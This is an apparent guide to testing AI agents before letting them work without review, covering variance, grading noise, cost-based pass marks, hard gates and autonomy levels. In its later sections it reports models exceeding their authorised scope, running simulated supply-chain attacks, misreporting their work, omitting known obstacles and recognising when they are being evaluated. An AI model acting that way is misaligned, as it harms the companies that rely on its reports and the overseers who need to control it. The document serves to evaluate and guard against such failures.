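If the team has room for a few more runs, it should also rerun every account that failed the first time. With a 90% success rate, about 22 of the 220 accounts will fail. About two of them would fail again if the agent is erratic, 12 if ρ is 0.5, and all 22 if the agent is patchy. So the team can tell from about 22 extra runs whether to build a retry or a filter. It must leave these reruns out of the success rate, because they cover only accounts that had already failed.

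The 20 accounts have to be chosen at random for the same reason. A team that also wants to know how dependable the agent is on disputed accounts can repeat runs on several of them, but should report those results separately.

To estimate ρ from the repeated accounts, the team first calculates *V*_w. For an account with *n* repeats, of which a share *p̂* succeeded, the variance between repeats is *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) × *n*/(*n* − 1), and *V*_w is the average of this variance over accounts. To get *V*_b, the team then subtracts *V*_w/*n* from the variance of *p̂* across accounts, because chance alone makes the observed rates differ between accounts.

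Mustahsan and colleagues' printed formula omits this subtraction, which probably explains much of their advice on repeats. They recommend 8 to 16 repeats for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because their estimates of ρ kept falling up to those numbers. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate was 0.43 with two repeats, 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. If the true value were 0.30, their formula would give about 0.48, 0.35 and 0.30 for the same numbers of repeats. A team that makes the subtraction has less reason to run 32 repeats and more reason to add cases.

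Even then, an estimate of ρ from a few cases is rough. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a benchmark in which agents submit rankings, reports a ρ of 0.655 for single-run scores, with a 95% interval from 0.389 to 0.846. With ten repeats, those limits correspond to design effects of 4.5 and 8.6, and a cautious planner would use 8.6.

### Estimating pass^k from repeats

The combination formula from τ-bench, C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) for *c* successes in *n* repeats, estimates pass^*k* correctly on average. Raising the observed success rate to the power *k* gives an estimate that is too high on average. For a case with a true success rate of 90% and ten repeats, the combination formula averages the correct pass^8 of 43%, while the eighth power of the observed rate averages 55%.

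Each case should have more than *k* repeats. With eight repeats, the estimate of pass^8 for a case can only be 0% or 100%, so a case that failed once looks the same as one that failed every time. For a case with a 90% success rate, the standard deviation of the estimate is 50 percentage points with eight repeats and 31 with 16. Averaging over many cases reduces this noise, but the individual estimates remain too crude to show which cases are unreliable.

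### How much results vary from run to run

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest measurement of this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests for the fixes. They ran each model in two harnesses at two temperature settings, and each of these 12 configurations attempted every problem ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. Within a configuration, the best of the ten passes through the problems scored between 2.2 and 6.0 points higher than the worst.

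Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at that setting, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then phrased its next thought slightly differently. In one run, it searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole folder, found the right place and solved the problem.

A temperature of zero can also make an agent worse. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, solved 31.4% of problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. A test should use the temperature the live agent will use, even if results look more repeatable at a lower one.

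DeepSWE-preview did better in the other harness, where it solved 34.4% of problems on an average run but only 15.5% on all five runs. For Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, the rates were 63.5% and 49.1%. If every problem were equally hard, the all-five rates would be 0.5% and 10%. Both models therefore solved some problems nearly every time, but many of their other successes depended on chance.

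Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine passes through the benchmark for each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Those figures are for comparing agents on the same 500 problems, and new problems add uncertainty. DeepSWE-preview's score varied from pass to pass with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which suggests a ρ of about 0.5. Averaging ten passes lowers the uncertainty to about 0.5 points for the same problems, but only to about 1.6 points for a new set of the same kind. A company that will receive new accounts needs the 1.6-point figure.

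Many cases hardly vary between repeats. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved ten, and had mixed results on the other 35. Variance within tasks was 34% of the total, which implies a ρ of about 0.66.

An agent's scores on the same long office workflow can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 tasks in 23 real business applications, and most tasks took more than 100 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one human resources workflow three times from the same reset state and earned 0, 0.21 and 0.68 of the available partial credit. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 on an expense claim, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 on it every time.

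Shi and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common such swings are. They do show that pass-or-fail consistency can hide large differences between runs. All three Sonnet runs failed to complete the workflow, so their outcomes were perfectly consistent, although one run did nothing useful and another did two thirds of the work. That difference would matter to whoever had to finish the job or clean up afterwards.

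Variation between repeats can be as large as the effect of changing the agent. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran 432 configurations of an agent five times each on four scientific tasks. They varied the model, the time limit, the instructions, and how the agent reasoned and checked its work. On the three tasks where they could compare results on a common scale, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeats of the same configuration, counting only runs that finished and made a real attempt. On an RNA-folding task, 72% of configurations finished in time on some repeats but not others.

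Their figure can't be used as 1 − ρ in the design effect, because it compares variation between repeats with variation between configurations, not between cases. It does show that a team shouldn't choose between two sets of instructions from one run of each.

### Separating the agent's noise from the grader's

If the grader is a language model, some of the variation between repeats comes from the grading. If an agent is right every time but the grader wrongly fails 2% of runs at random, the measured pass^8 would be 85%, and the agent would look erratic. The team can measure how much variation the grader adds by saving the runs and grading each one several times.

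*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that read images and use tools on a simulated phone. The team ran the whole test three times with each of two models, and separately graded one fixed set of runs from each model three times.

| Model | Standard deviation over full reruns | Standard deviation over regrading alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.21 points | 0.95 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.70 points | 0.79 points |

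For GPT-5.4, the grader would account for about 60% of the variance. For Kimi K2.6, scores varied more across regradings than across full reruns, which can't be true in the long run because every full rerun includes a fresh grading. Three reruns are too few to separate the agent's variance from the grader's precisely. Still, the grader's share is clearly too large to ignore, and a team that blamed all the variation on the agent would try to fix the agent for variation that the grader caused.

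Regrading the same runs can show that a grader is inconsistent, but not that it is biased. In a sample of 100 runs, Ma and colleagues' grader passed 34, while a majority vote of three human experts passed 44. Grading those runs again would mostly reproduce the same mistakes.

### Runs that fail together

Ten repeats of a case made in one afternoon also share the same model version, servers and quota. Mustahsan and colleagues list slow responses, rate limits and timeouts among the causes of variation between repeats, and all of these can affect many runs at once. If the provider has an outage while the agent is repeating one account, all ten runs fail, and the account looks impossible for the agent to handle. The team may then needlessly send all similar accounts to a person.

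The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose that on one day in twenty the model provider is overloaded and the agent succeeds on only 50% of accounts, while on other days it succeeds on 98%. Its true success rate across all days is 95.6%. A team that does all its testing on one day has a 95% chance of choosing a good day and measuring a success rate of about 98%.

Runs on the same day are correlated, as repeats of the same case are, so the design effect applies to days too. In this example, the correlation within a day is about 0.26, so 300 runs on one day give about as much information as four independent runs. Spread evenly over 20 days, the same 300 runs give about as much information as 65 independent runs, and the test has a 64% chance of including at least one bad day.

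To keep shared failures from distorting the results, the team can:

- run each repeat of a case on a different day, and at the hours when the live agent will work;
- go through all the chosen cases once before starting the next round of repeats, in a new random order each time;
- include the busiest periods, such as the end of the month;
- record the time, model version and harness version of every run;
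- rerun the same few cases every day, so that a sudden change in their results reveals a change in the model or the systems around it.

Spreading the runs out also gives the provider more time to change the model. The team can't pool runs from before and after such a change, so it should keep the same version throughout the trial if the provider allows this.

Results don't always differ between sessions. *Contain, Conform, Compare* ran each of its 128 tasks eight times, split between two sessions, and the agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one and 97 of 512 in the other. Chance alone would often produce a larger difference. But two sessions would probably miss a problem that occurs one day in twenty.

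## From results to a go or no-go decision

A test gives a lower confidence bound on the agent's success rate. To make a decision, the company needs a required success rate to compare with that bound, and a list of things the agent must never do. It should write both down before the first run, because people easily find reasons to lower the pass mark once they have seen the results.

### Deriving the pass mark from costs

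Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one run, *d* the share of failures that the reviewer catches, and *L* the cost of a failure that nobody catches. If the agent's success rate is *p*, the average cost per run is

with review: *c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*

without review: (1 − *p*)*L*.

Working without review is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*dL* is less than *c*, which means that

*p* > 1 − *c*/(*dL*).

Suppose reviewing an account costs $40 and catches every failure, and a missed error costs $2,000. The required reliability is then 1 − 40/2,000, or 98%. At that rate, the agent gets one account in 50 wrong on average. The company would break even, because that error costs $2,000, the same as reviewing all 50 accounts.

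| Cost of a missed error | Required reliability | Clean runs needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 90% | 29 |
| $800 | 95% | 59 |
| $2,000 | 98% | 149 |
| $4,000 | 99% | 299 |
| $40,000 | 99.9% | 2,995 |

The earlier target of a 90% chance of a clean week over forty accounts required a success rate of 99.74%. By the same formula, with review at $40, requiring that rate makes sense only if a missed error costs about $15,000. A company whose errors cost $2,000 would keep paying for review long after review had stopped being worthwhile.

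Errors that the reviewer catches still cost money to correct. If a correction costs $90, catching an error saves $1,910 instead of $2,000, and the requirement falls to 97.9%. The reviewer's catch rate makes more difference. The requirement is 97.5% if the reviewer catches 80% of failures, and 96% if the reviewer catches only half. Careless review lowers the requirement because it is worth little, but improving the review is usually better than accepting the lower requirement.

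A reviewer's catch rate probably falls as the agent gets better. An accountant who finds one error in 50 accounts has little reason to read the next account closely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of agents whose users' only role is to approve actions. The company can measure the catch rate by adding accounts with planted errors to those the reviewer checks.

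### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses one average cost for all failures, but some failures cost far more than others. Suppose that of 100 missed errors, 99 cost $200 each to fix and one sends $180,000 to the wrong company. The average is about $2,000, and 90% of it comes from the rare error. If 2% of runs fail, the rare error occurs about once in 5,000 accounts, so a test of 160 accounts has only a 3% chance of including one. The company therefore has to estimate *L* from past losses and the largest payment the agent could make. Capping that payment is often the cheapest way to lower the requirement.

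A company's estimate of *L* may also leave out harm to others. A supplier whose invoice the agent wrongly marks as paid may have to borrow to cover wages. If that costs the supplier another $2,000, a company that counts the harm needs 99% reliability instead of 98%. Rabanser and colleagues cite a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice. Businesses that followed that advice would be the ones breaking the law, so the city's own costs would be a poor guide to how reliable the chatbot needed to be.

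Some losses are too large or permanent to treat as one cost among others. A company may never recover a payment to a fraudster, or customer records that the agent has sent to a stranger. The formula also doesn't account for timing. If a changed export format makes forty accounts fail in the same week, the company loses $80,000 that week, which a small firm might not survive even if the long-run average were acceptable.

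Most of these omissions raise the true requirement, so the company should treat the calculated figure as a minimum. The requirement may be lower if reviewers make correct work worse, which Feng and colleagues suggest could happen when material is too complex for the user to follow. A company whose accountants sometimes "correct" accounts that were right should add those mistakes to the cost of review.

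### Hard gates

A hard gate covers an act so damaging that no success rate makes up for it. For supplier accounts, the gates might cover changing a supplier's bank details, deleting ledger entries, using a login the agent wasn't given, and claiming to have made a check that it skipped. The last is included because a false report can hide any other kind of failure.

An average can hide such acts, so Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score. They calculate a separate safety score by multiplying the breach rate by the average severity of a breach and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that commits the worst kind of breach in 1% of runs scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor one in 4% of runs. If this score were averaged equally with three others, the first agent's breaches would lower the total by only 0.0025, which slightly better handling of reworded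 instructions would offset.

A gate that requires only a test with no failures is easier to pass when the test is smaller. The next table applies the zero-failure rule to breaches for a company with 2,000 accounts a year.

| Runs with no breach | Highest breach rate still compatible, 95% confidence | Breaches a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 278 |
| 160 | 1.9% | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 |
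| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.6 |

Where it can, the company should therefore make the act impossible instead of relying on the test. An agent without write access to suppliers' bank details can't change them. Permissions can't prevent a false report, so for that gate the team needs either a great many runs or cases designed to provoke false reports.

OpenAI built a test of the second kind after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model exceeds its authority. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

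A fall from 48% to zero is good evidence that the newer model behaves better in those situations, but weak evidence about others. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install). The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. OpenAI's test and the Institute's used different tasks and safeguards, so both results can be right. A buyer who had seen only OpenAI's result would have expected the newer model to stay within its limits in the Institute's test too.

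OpenAI also ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A sample of that size can reveal a breach that happens once in several thousand tasks, if the monitor recognises it.

### The rule

The decision then follows in order:

1. Before the test, fix the required reliability, the hard gates, the kinds of account that will have separate results, and the number of runs and permitted failures for each. Write down any narrower permission that the company would accept instead.
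2. Run the agent at the duration tier of the real work. Results from shorter accounts don't count towards the bound.
3. If the agent breaches a hard gate in any run, refuse it, whatever its success rate. If the developers then fix the fault, start the count again from zero.
4. Approve unreviewed work for a kind of account only if the lower confidence bound for that kind meets the requirement.
5. For every other kind, run a larger test on new accounts, narrow the permission until the requirement is below the bound, or keep the review.

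Testing four kinds of account separately against a 98% requirement takes at least 149 runs for each kind, or 596 in total. A company should approve the kinds one at a time, because an agent with a 99.5% success rate on every kind has a 47% chance of completing 149 clean runs on any given kind, but only a 5% chance on all four. A rare kind may not justify its own test. For disputed accounts, 16 clean runs would show only that the agent succeeds at least 83% of the time, so a person can keep handling them.

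### A worked decision

A company has supplier accounts that each take a clerk three hours. An accountant's review takes half an hour and costs $40, and the company assumes that it catches every error. A missed error costs $2,000, so the agent must complete at least 98% of accounts without error to work without review.

The company also writes down a fallback in which the agent posts its entries without review, but payments wait until the month-end checks, which find most errors before any money leaves. This reduces the average cost of an error that gets past the agent to $800 and the requirement to 95%.

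The team takes 160 different accounts from the past year, 150 in the company's own currency and ten in foreign currencies, and runs the agent once on each at full length. To show a 98% success rate, the agent needs 149 runs with no failures or 236 with one. So for the accounts in the company's own currency, a single failure rules out full approval.

The agent succeeds in 157 of the 160 runs, or 98.1%, and breaches no gate. That rate is high enough for approval, but its lower confidence bound, 95.2%, is too low. An agent with a true success rate of 96% would do at least this well in 11% of such tests. Using that agent would save the company $40 of review per account, but its errors would cost $80.

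A company that wants the lowest average cost could reasonably approve the agent anyway, but the expected saving is so small that modest doubt about the rate could erase it. At the best estimate of 98.1%, errors cost $37.50 per account, $2.50 less than review. If the team starts from a prior that treats every rate as equally likely, the posterior mean is 97.5%, at which errors cost $49, and the probability that the true rate exceeds 98% is about 40%. A more favourable prior would make approval the cheaper choice.

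Dropping review would save $2.50 per account if the agent's true rate equals the observed rate, but lose $56 per account if it equals the lower bound. The company can drop review later, once it has more evidence, but it may never recover a wrong payment. It therefore doesn't allow unreviewed work under the 98% requirement. The agent may still meet that requirement, since even an agent with a true rate of 99% would fail at least one of 160 accounts four times in five.

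The results justify part of the fallback. In the company's own currency, the agent got 149 of 150 accounts right, which gives a lower bound of 96.9%, above the 95% that the fallback requires. Even at that lower bound, errors would cost an average of about $25 per account. The agent may post these reconciliations without review while the payments wait. In foreign currencies, it got 8 of 10 accounts right, which gives a lower bound of 49%. It may prepare those accounts, but the accountant has to read each one before it is posted.

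Comparing one bound with two requirements doesn't increase the risk of a wrong approval, because both comparisons are sound whenever the true rate is above the bound. The hold on payments should be enforced outside the agent, so that the agent in service is still the one the team tested.

If the team wants to exclude a type of account after seeing which runs failed, it needs a new test. Suppose the three failed accounts all had scanned statements, as did seven others. Excluding those ten leaves 150 runs with no failures and raises the lower bound to just over 98%. But that bound is unreliable because the team chose the feature after seeing the results, and three failures nearly always have some feature in common. Scans may be a real weakness, and if they are, the agent should pass a new test on 149 accounts without them.

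The company could instead test the same agent on more accounts. Showing a success rate of at least 98%, with up to three failures allowed, takes 386 new runs. An agent with a true rate of 98.1% would pass that test only about 7% of the time, while one with a true rate of 99.5% would pass about 87% of the time. Unless the developers have improved the agent or have reason to think it was unlucky, the company is probably better off paying for review.

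### Degrees of autonomy

In the example, the agent receives one of several possible permissions, which fall between a reviewer reading every account and reading none. The next table adds costs to the example. A clerk costs $90 per account, an agent run costs $10, and a clerk redoes any account the reviewer finds wrong. For simplicity, we assume that clerks make no mistakes.

| Permission | What the agent does | Success rate needed |
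|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Proposes matches while the clerk reconciles | Enough to save the clerk time |
| Prepare | Drafts the whole reconciliation but can't post it | 56% |
| Act after approval | Posts the entries once the accountant approves | 56% if the accountant catches every error, 92% if 80% |
| Act within limits | Posts alone, while payments wait for month-end checks | 95% |
| Act without review | Posts and pays alone | 98% |

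The 56% is the success rate above which a reviewed agent is cheaper than a clerk. The run and the review cost $50 per account, which leaves $40 of the clerk's $90 to cover failures. Redoing a failed account costs $90, so the agent can fail up to 44% of the time. If the accountant misses one error in five, each failure costs $472 on average, and the agent can fail only 8% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. In the table, the same agent on the same accounts may need a success rate anywhere from 56% to 98%. The required rate also depends heavily on the person who checks the work. If the approver is inattentive, an agent that acts after approval needs nearly the same success rate as one that acts alone within limits.

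Scales of this kind are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment and compares them with the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use. It adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels for agents and requires stricter controls at each higher level.

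Feng and colleagues name their levels of autonomy after the user's role. An *operator* directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and tasks with it. A *consultant* gives advice and preferences while the agent leads, an *approver* deals only with obstacles and consequential actions, and an *observer* can only watch the agent or switch it off. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action or let a weak one work alone on a simple, well-defined job.

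*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) instead ranks agents by the effects they can have. At the first level, an agent only observes. At the second it can analyse and propose, at the third it can act after human approval, at the fourth it can act alone within set limits, and at the fifth it can also delegate its authority to other agents.

For unreviewed work, the second scale is more useful, because the company's risk depends mainly on whether an error can take effect before anyone checks it. An agent that reconciles an account alone for three hours and hands over a draft is near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, since it needs almost no input from its user along the way. But it can't change the ledger, so on the second scale it only proposes changes.

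Feng and colleagues also sketch a way to find an agent's level by testing. The agent first attempts the tasks without help. If its success rate is below a threshold *T*, a user gives approvals in the next round, advice in the round after that, and then more active help, until the agent reaches *T*. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed.

The sketch doesn't set *T* and uses the same value at every level, although an agent that works alone needs a higher success rate than one with a collaborator. It also compares *T* with the observed rate instead of a lower bound. With *T* at 98%, the agent in the worked example would pass in the first round and count as fully autonomous.

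Their proposal for *autonomy certificates* is easier to adopt. An outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or METR, would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and the body would run its own private tests. Any change to the agent or its environment could invalidate the certificate and require the developer to renew it. A company can write an internal certificate that states the agent's version, the kinds and lengths of account it may handle, and its limits.

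Wang and colleagues, who matched benchmark tasks to occupations, use "autonomy" to mean how well an agent performs as tasks become more complex. They intend their measurements to help people choose how closely to work with an agent. This is compatible with using the word for the permission a company gives an agent, because the measured success rate limits how much permission the company can justify, and the company can still give less.

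### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model did better work than its predecessor but followed its instructions less closely. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it showed more deceptive behaviour than the previous model in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users about its work.

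Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become more capable at complex tasks and gave up on them less often. It sometimes used external tools or services even when that could be unsafe. These changes may be connected, because an agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle has more chances to bypass a limit. Jain said it was difficult to find the right balance between the two.

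OpenAI did not let better task performance make up for worse conduct, so its decision resembles a hard gate. But Jain described safety as involving a trade-off, and gave no figure for the threshold in the published remarks. With a hard gate, the company would state in advance which act, or what rate of it, rules out release.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI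 released them with a weakness in one of the two areas that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1, though the published results don't show whether it was as severe.

This kind of omission could be serious for a company that reconciles accounts. If an agent can't open one page of a statement and reports the account as finished without mentioning the problem, the accountant has no reason to check. The team should include accounts with a known obstacle in the test and fail any run whose final report doesn't mention the obstacle.

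The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a clean test record overstates how well it will behave in real use. Realistic copies of old accounts, including their messy mailboxes, are harder to recognise as a test than a few tidy invented accounts.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, describes controls that change as a model reaches more people. OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale when the models are released. A company can give its own agent more independence in similar stages, starting it in a sandbox, then having it write drafts that an accountant reads, and only then letting it post without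 review.

### Published thresholds

The thresholds that AI laboratories publish in their safety frameworks describe how dangerous a model's abilities could be, so a company can't use them to decide how often an agent must reconcile an account correctly before it works without review. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels cover areas such as cybersecurity, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. Feng and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind likewise treat the ability to complete certain multi-step tasks alone as a sign of risk.

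The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also leaves organisations to decide how much risk to tolerate. It asks them to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and to decide whether to deploy it. The UK AI Security Institute's result for GPT-6 Astra compared models and likewise set no pass mark for deployment.

Regulators in older fields set numerical targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They recommend that organisations set minimum consistency and safety thresholds before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot to production, but leave the values to each organisation.

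Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in *New Paper*, a summary of the Princeton study for general readers, that autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level, because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the last.

This is their judgement rather than an experimental result, but the cost formula shows what kind of work it would suit. If a review costs $40 and catches every failure, the right requirement is 99.9% when a missed error costs $40,000 and 99.999% when it costs $4 million. Showing that an agent meets 99.999% would take almost 300,000 runs without a failure.

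## When testing cannot supply enough evidence

Some requirements are too strict to test. Showing a failure rate of at most one in 100,000 takes 300,000 runs without a failure. If each run takes two hours, one copy of the agent would need about 68 years of continuous work to complete them. A thousand copies in parallel would finish in 25 days, but at $10 a run the test would still cost $3 million.

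### What parallel running leaves out

Running copies of the agent in parallel saves time but doesn't provide more accounts to test on. To give each of 300,000 runs its own account, a company with 2,000 supplier accounts a year would need 150 years of records, so it would have to generate most of the accounts. Suppose one real account in 10,000 has a feature that always makes the agent fail, and the generator omits that feature. The agent could complete all 300,000 runs without a failure and still fail on real accounts ten times as often as the requirement allows.

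The copies also share causes of failure because they run on the same days, so a 25-day test samples only 25 days of server conditions, however many runs it contains. It probably includes one month-end and no year-end. If suppliers change their statement formats the following month, the test provides no evidence of how the agent will handle the new ones.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes the same shift in safety-critical software. Faster, cheaper computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, but doubts about the test software and the grader then limited the claims those tests could support.

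### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a control system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, it would take more than a million years of testing to see a single failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

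Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could fix faults as they found them and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing faster than real time helps only systems that receive few inputs and process each one quickly. For those systems, Butler and Finelli add, checking each answer often takes longer than producing it.

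Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If a team knows nothing about a system except that it has worked for some time without failing, the chance that it will work for the same time again is only 50%. For an agent with *n* clean runs, the chance that the next *m* are also clean is about

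*n* / (*n* + *m*).

So an agent with 500 clean runs has about a 20% chance of getting through a year of 2,000 accounts without a failure.

A developer's good record adds little evidence. If a development method has succeeded in all ten earlier projects, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding in the next, which is far too low to support a claim of one failure in 100,000.

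The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths occurred at about the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

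Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could supply enough evidence about injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths. In a mailing-list reply, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. A hundred cars driving 10,000 miles each could then supply the evidence in a year, and seat belts and air bags would still keep most crashes from killing anyone.

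Bishop's substitution works only if crashes involving driverless cars are no deadlier than those involving human drivers. Similarly, a team can count wrong ledger entries instead of lost payments only if the company's payment controls stop at least as large a share of the agent's errors as of a clerk's.

### Bringing other evidence into the calculation

The 275-million-mile figure leaves out everything the developer knows before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) includes this knowledge through *conservative Bayesian inference*. An ordinary Bayesian estimate needs a complete prior distribution, which few people can justify. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target, and then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with it.

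Let θ be the confidence before the test that the failure rate is no higher than a target ε. After *n* runs without a failure, the confidence that it is below a less strict limit *f* is at least

θ(1 − ε)^*n* / (θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *f*)^*n*).

The next table applies this to cars and to an agent that must fail at most once in 100,000 runs. Each target is a hundred times stricter than the limit.

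| Confidence before the test that the system meets the target | Miles without a death | Agent runs without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 519,000 |
| 50% | 273 million | 297,000 |
| 90% | 69 million | 75,000 |
| Zero-failure rule, for comparison | 275 million | 300,000 |

Strong prior confidence reduces the testing required by three quarters, but the assessor has to justify that confidence. Zhao and colleagues would base it on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify those by conventional methods. A language model provides no comparable grounds for confidence. The method also penalizes failures heavily. After one death, it requires 3.9 billion miles to support a stricter limit, compared with about 1.2 billion for a Bayesian estimate that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely.

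The simple parts around the agent are easier to justify than the agent itself. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that engineers should build life-critical systems in a form they can analyse, so that the systems' reliability doesn't depend on quantities nobody can measure. A *safety case*, a written argument with evidence for each step, can combine test results with this kind of analysis. Without needing 300,000 runs, tests might show that the agent gets at least 98% of accounts right, and an inspection of the bank's settings might show that no unapproved payment can exceed $1,000.

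### Limits and reversible actions

A cap on payments lowers the required reliability, which can also greatly reduce the testing needed. If a $40 review catches every error and a mistake could lose $40,000, the agent needs 99.9% reliability to pay without review, which takes 2,995 clean runs to show. If the bank refuses every payment above $1,000 unless a person approves it, and a failed account involves only one payment, the requirement falls to 96%, which takes 74 clean runs to show. The company also needs a limit on the total, because forty wrong payments of $1,000 in a week would still cost $40,000.

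The limit has to be in the bank's or the ledger's own settings, and the means of recovery must also be out of the agent's reach. A backup, for example, makes deletion reversible only if the agent can't delete the backup too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) discusses a database incident in which the same failure could affect both the primary data and the recovery data.

Reversing an action also depends on someone noticing the error in time. If the bank can recall a payment within a day but the company finds errors only at month-end, the payment is irreversible in practice. Holding payments until after the month-end checks, as in the earlier example, solves this.

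An agent may also crash after sending a payment but before recording it, and a restarted run may then pay again. Jarmak's remedy is to record an identifier for the operation before carrying it out and to reuse it on the retry, so that the receiving system can recognise the repeat.

### What a checkpoint does to the requirement

A checkpoint just before an irreversible step lets the agent fail more often without more errors getting through. If the whole process must succeed at a rate *R*, and the checkpoint catches a share *d* of the agent's failures, the agent itself needs a success rate of

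1 − (1 − *R*)/(1 − *d*).

With a checkpoint that catches 95% of failures, the agent may fail twenty times as often.

| Required of the whole process | Clean runs without a checkpoint | Required of the agent with a 95% checkpoint | Clean runs with the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 149 | 60% | 6 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 98% | 149 |
| 99.999% | about 300,000 | 99.98% | about 15,000 |

These figures assume that the checkpoint catches 95% of errors, which the team also has to show. It can, for example, plant errors in finished accounts and count how many the checkpoint catches. To be 95% sure of the combined result, the team can require 97.5% confidence in both the agent's error rate and the checkpoint's catch rate. For a 99.9% requirement, that takes 183 clean runs by the agent and 72 planted errors, all caught, instead of 2,995 clean runs.

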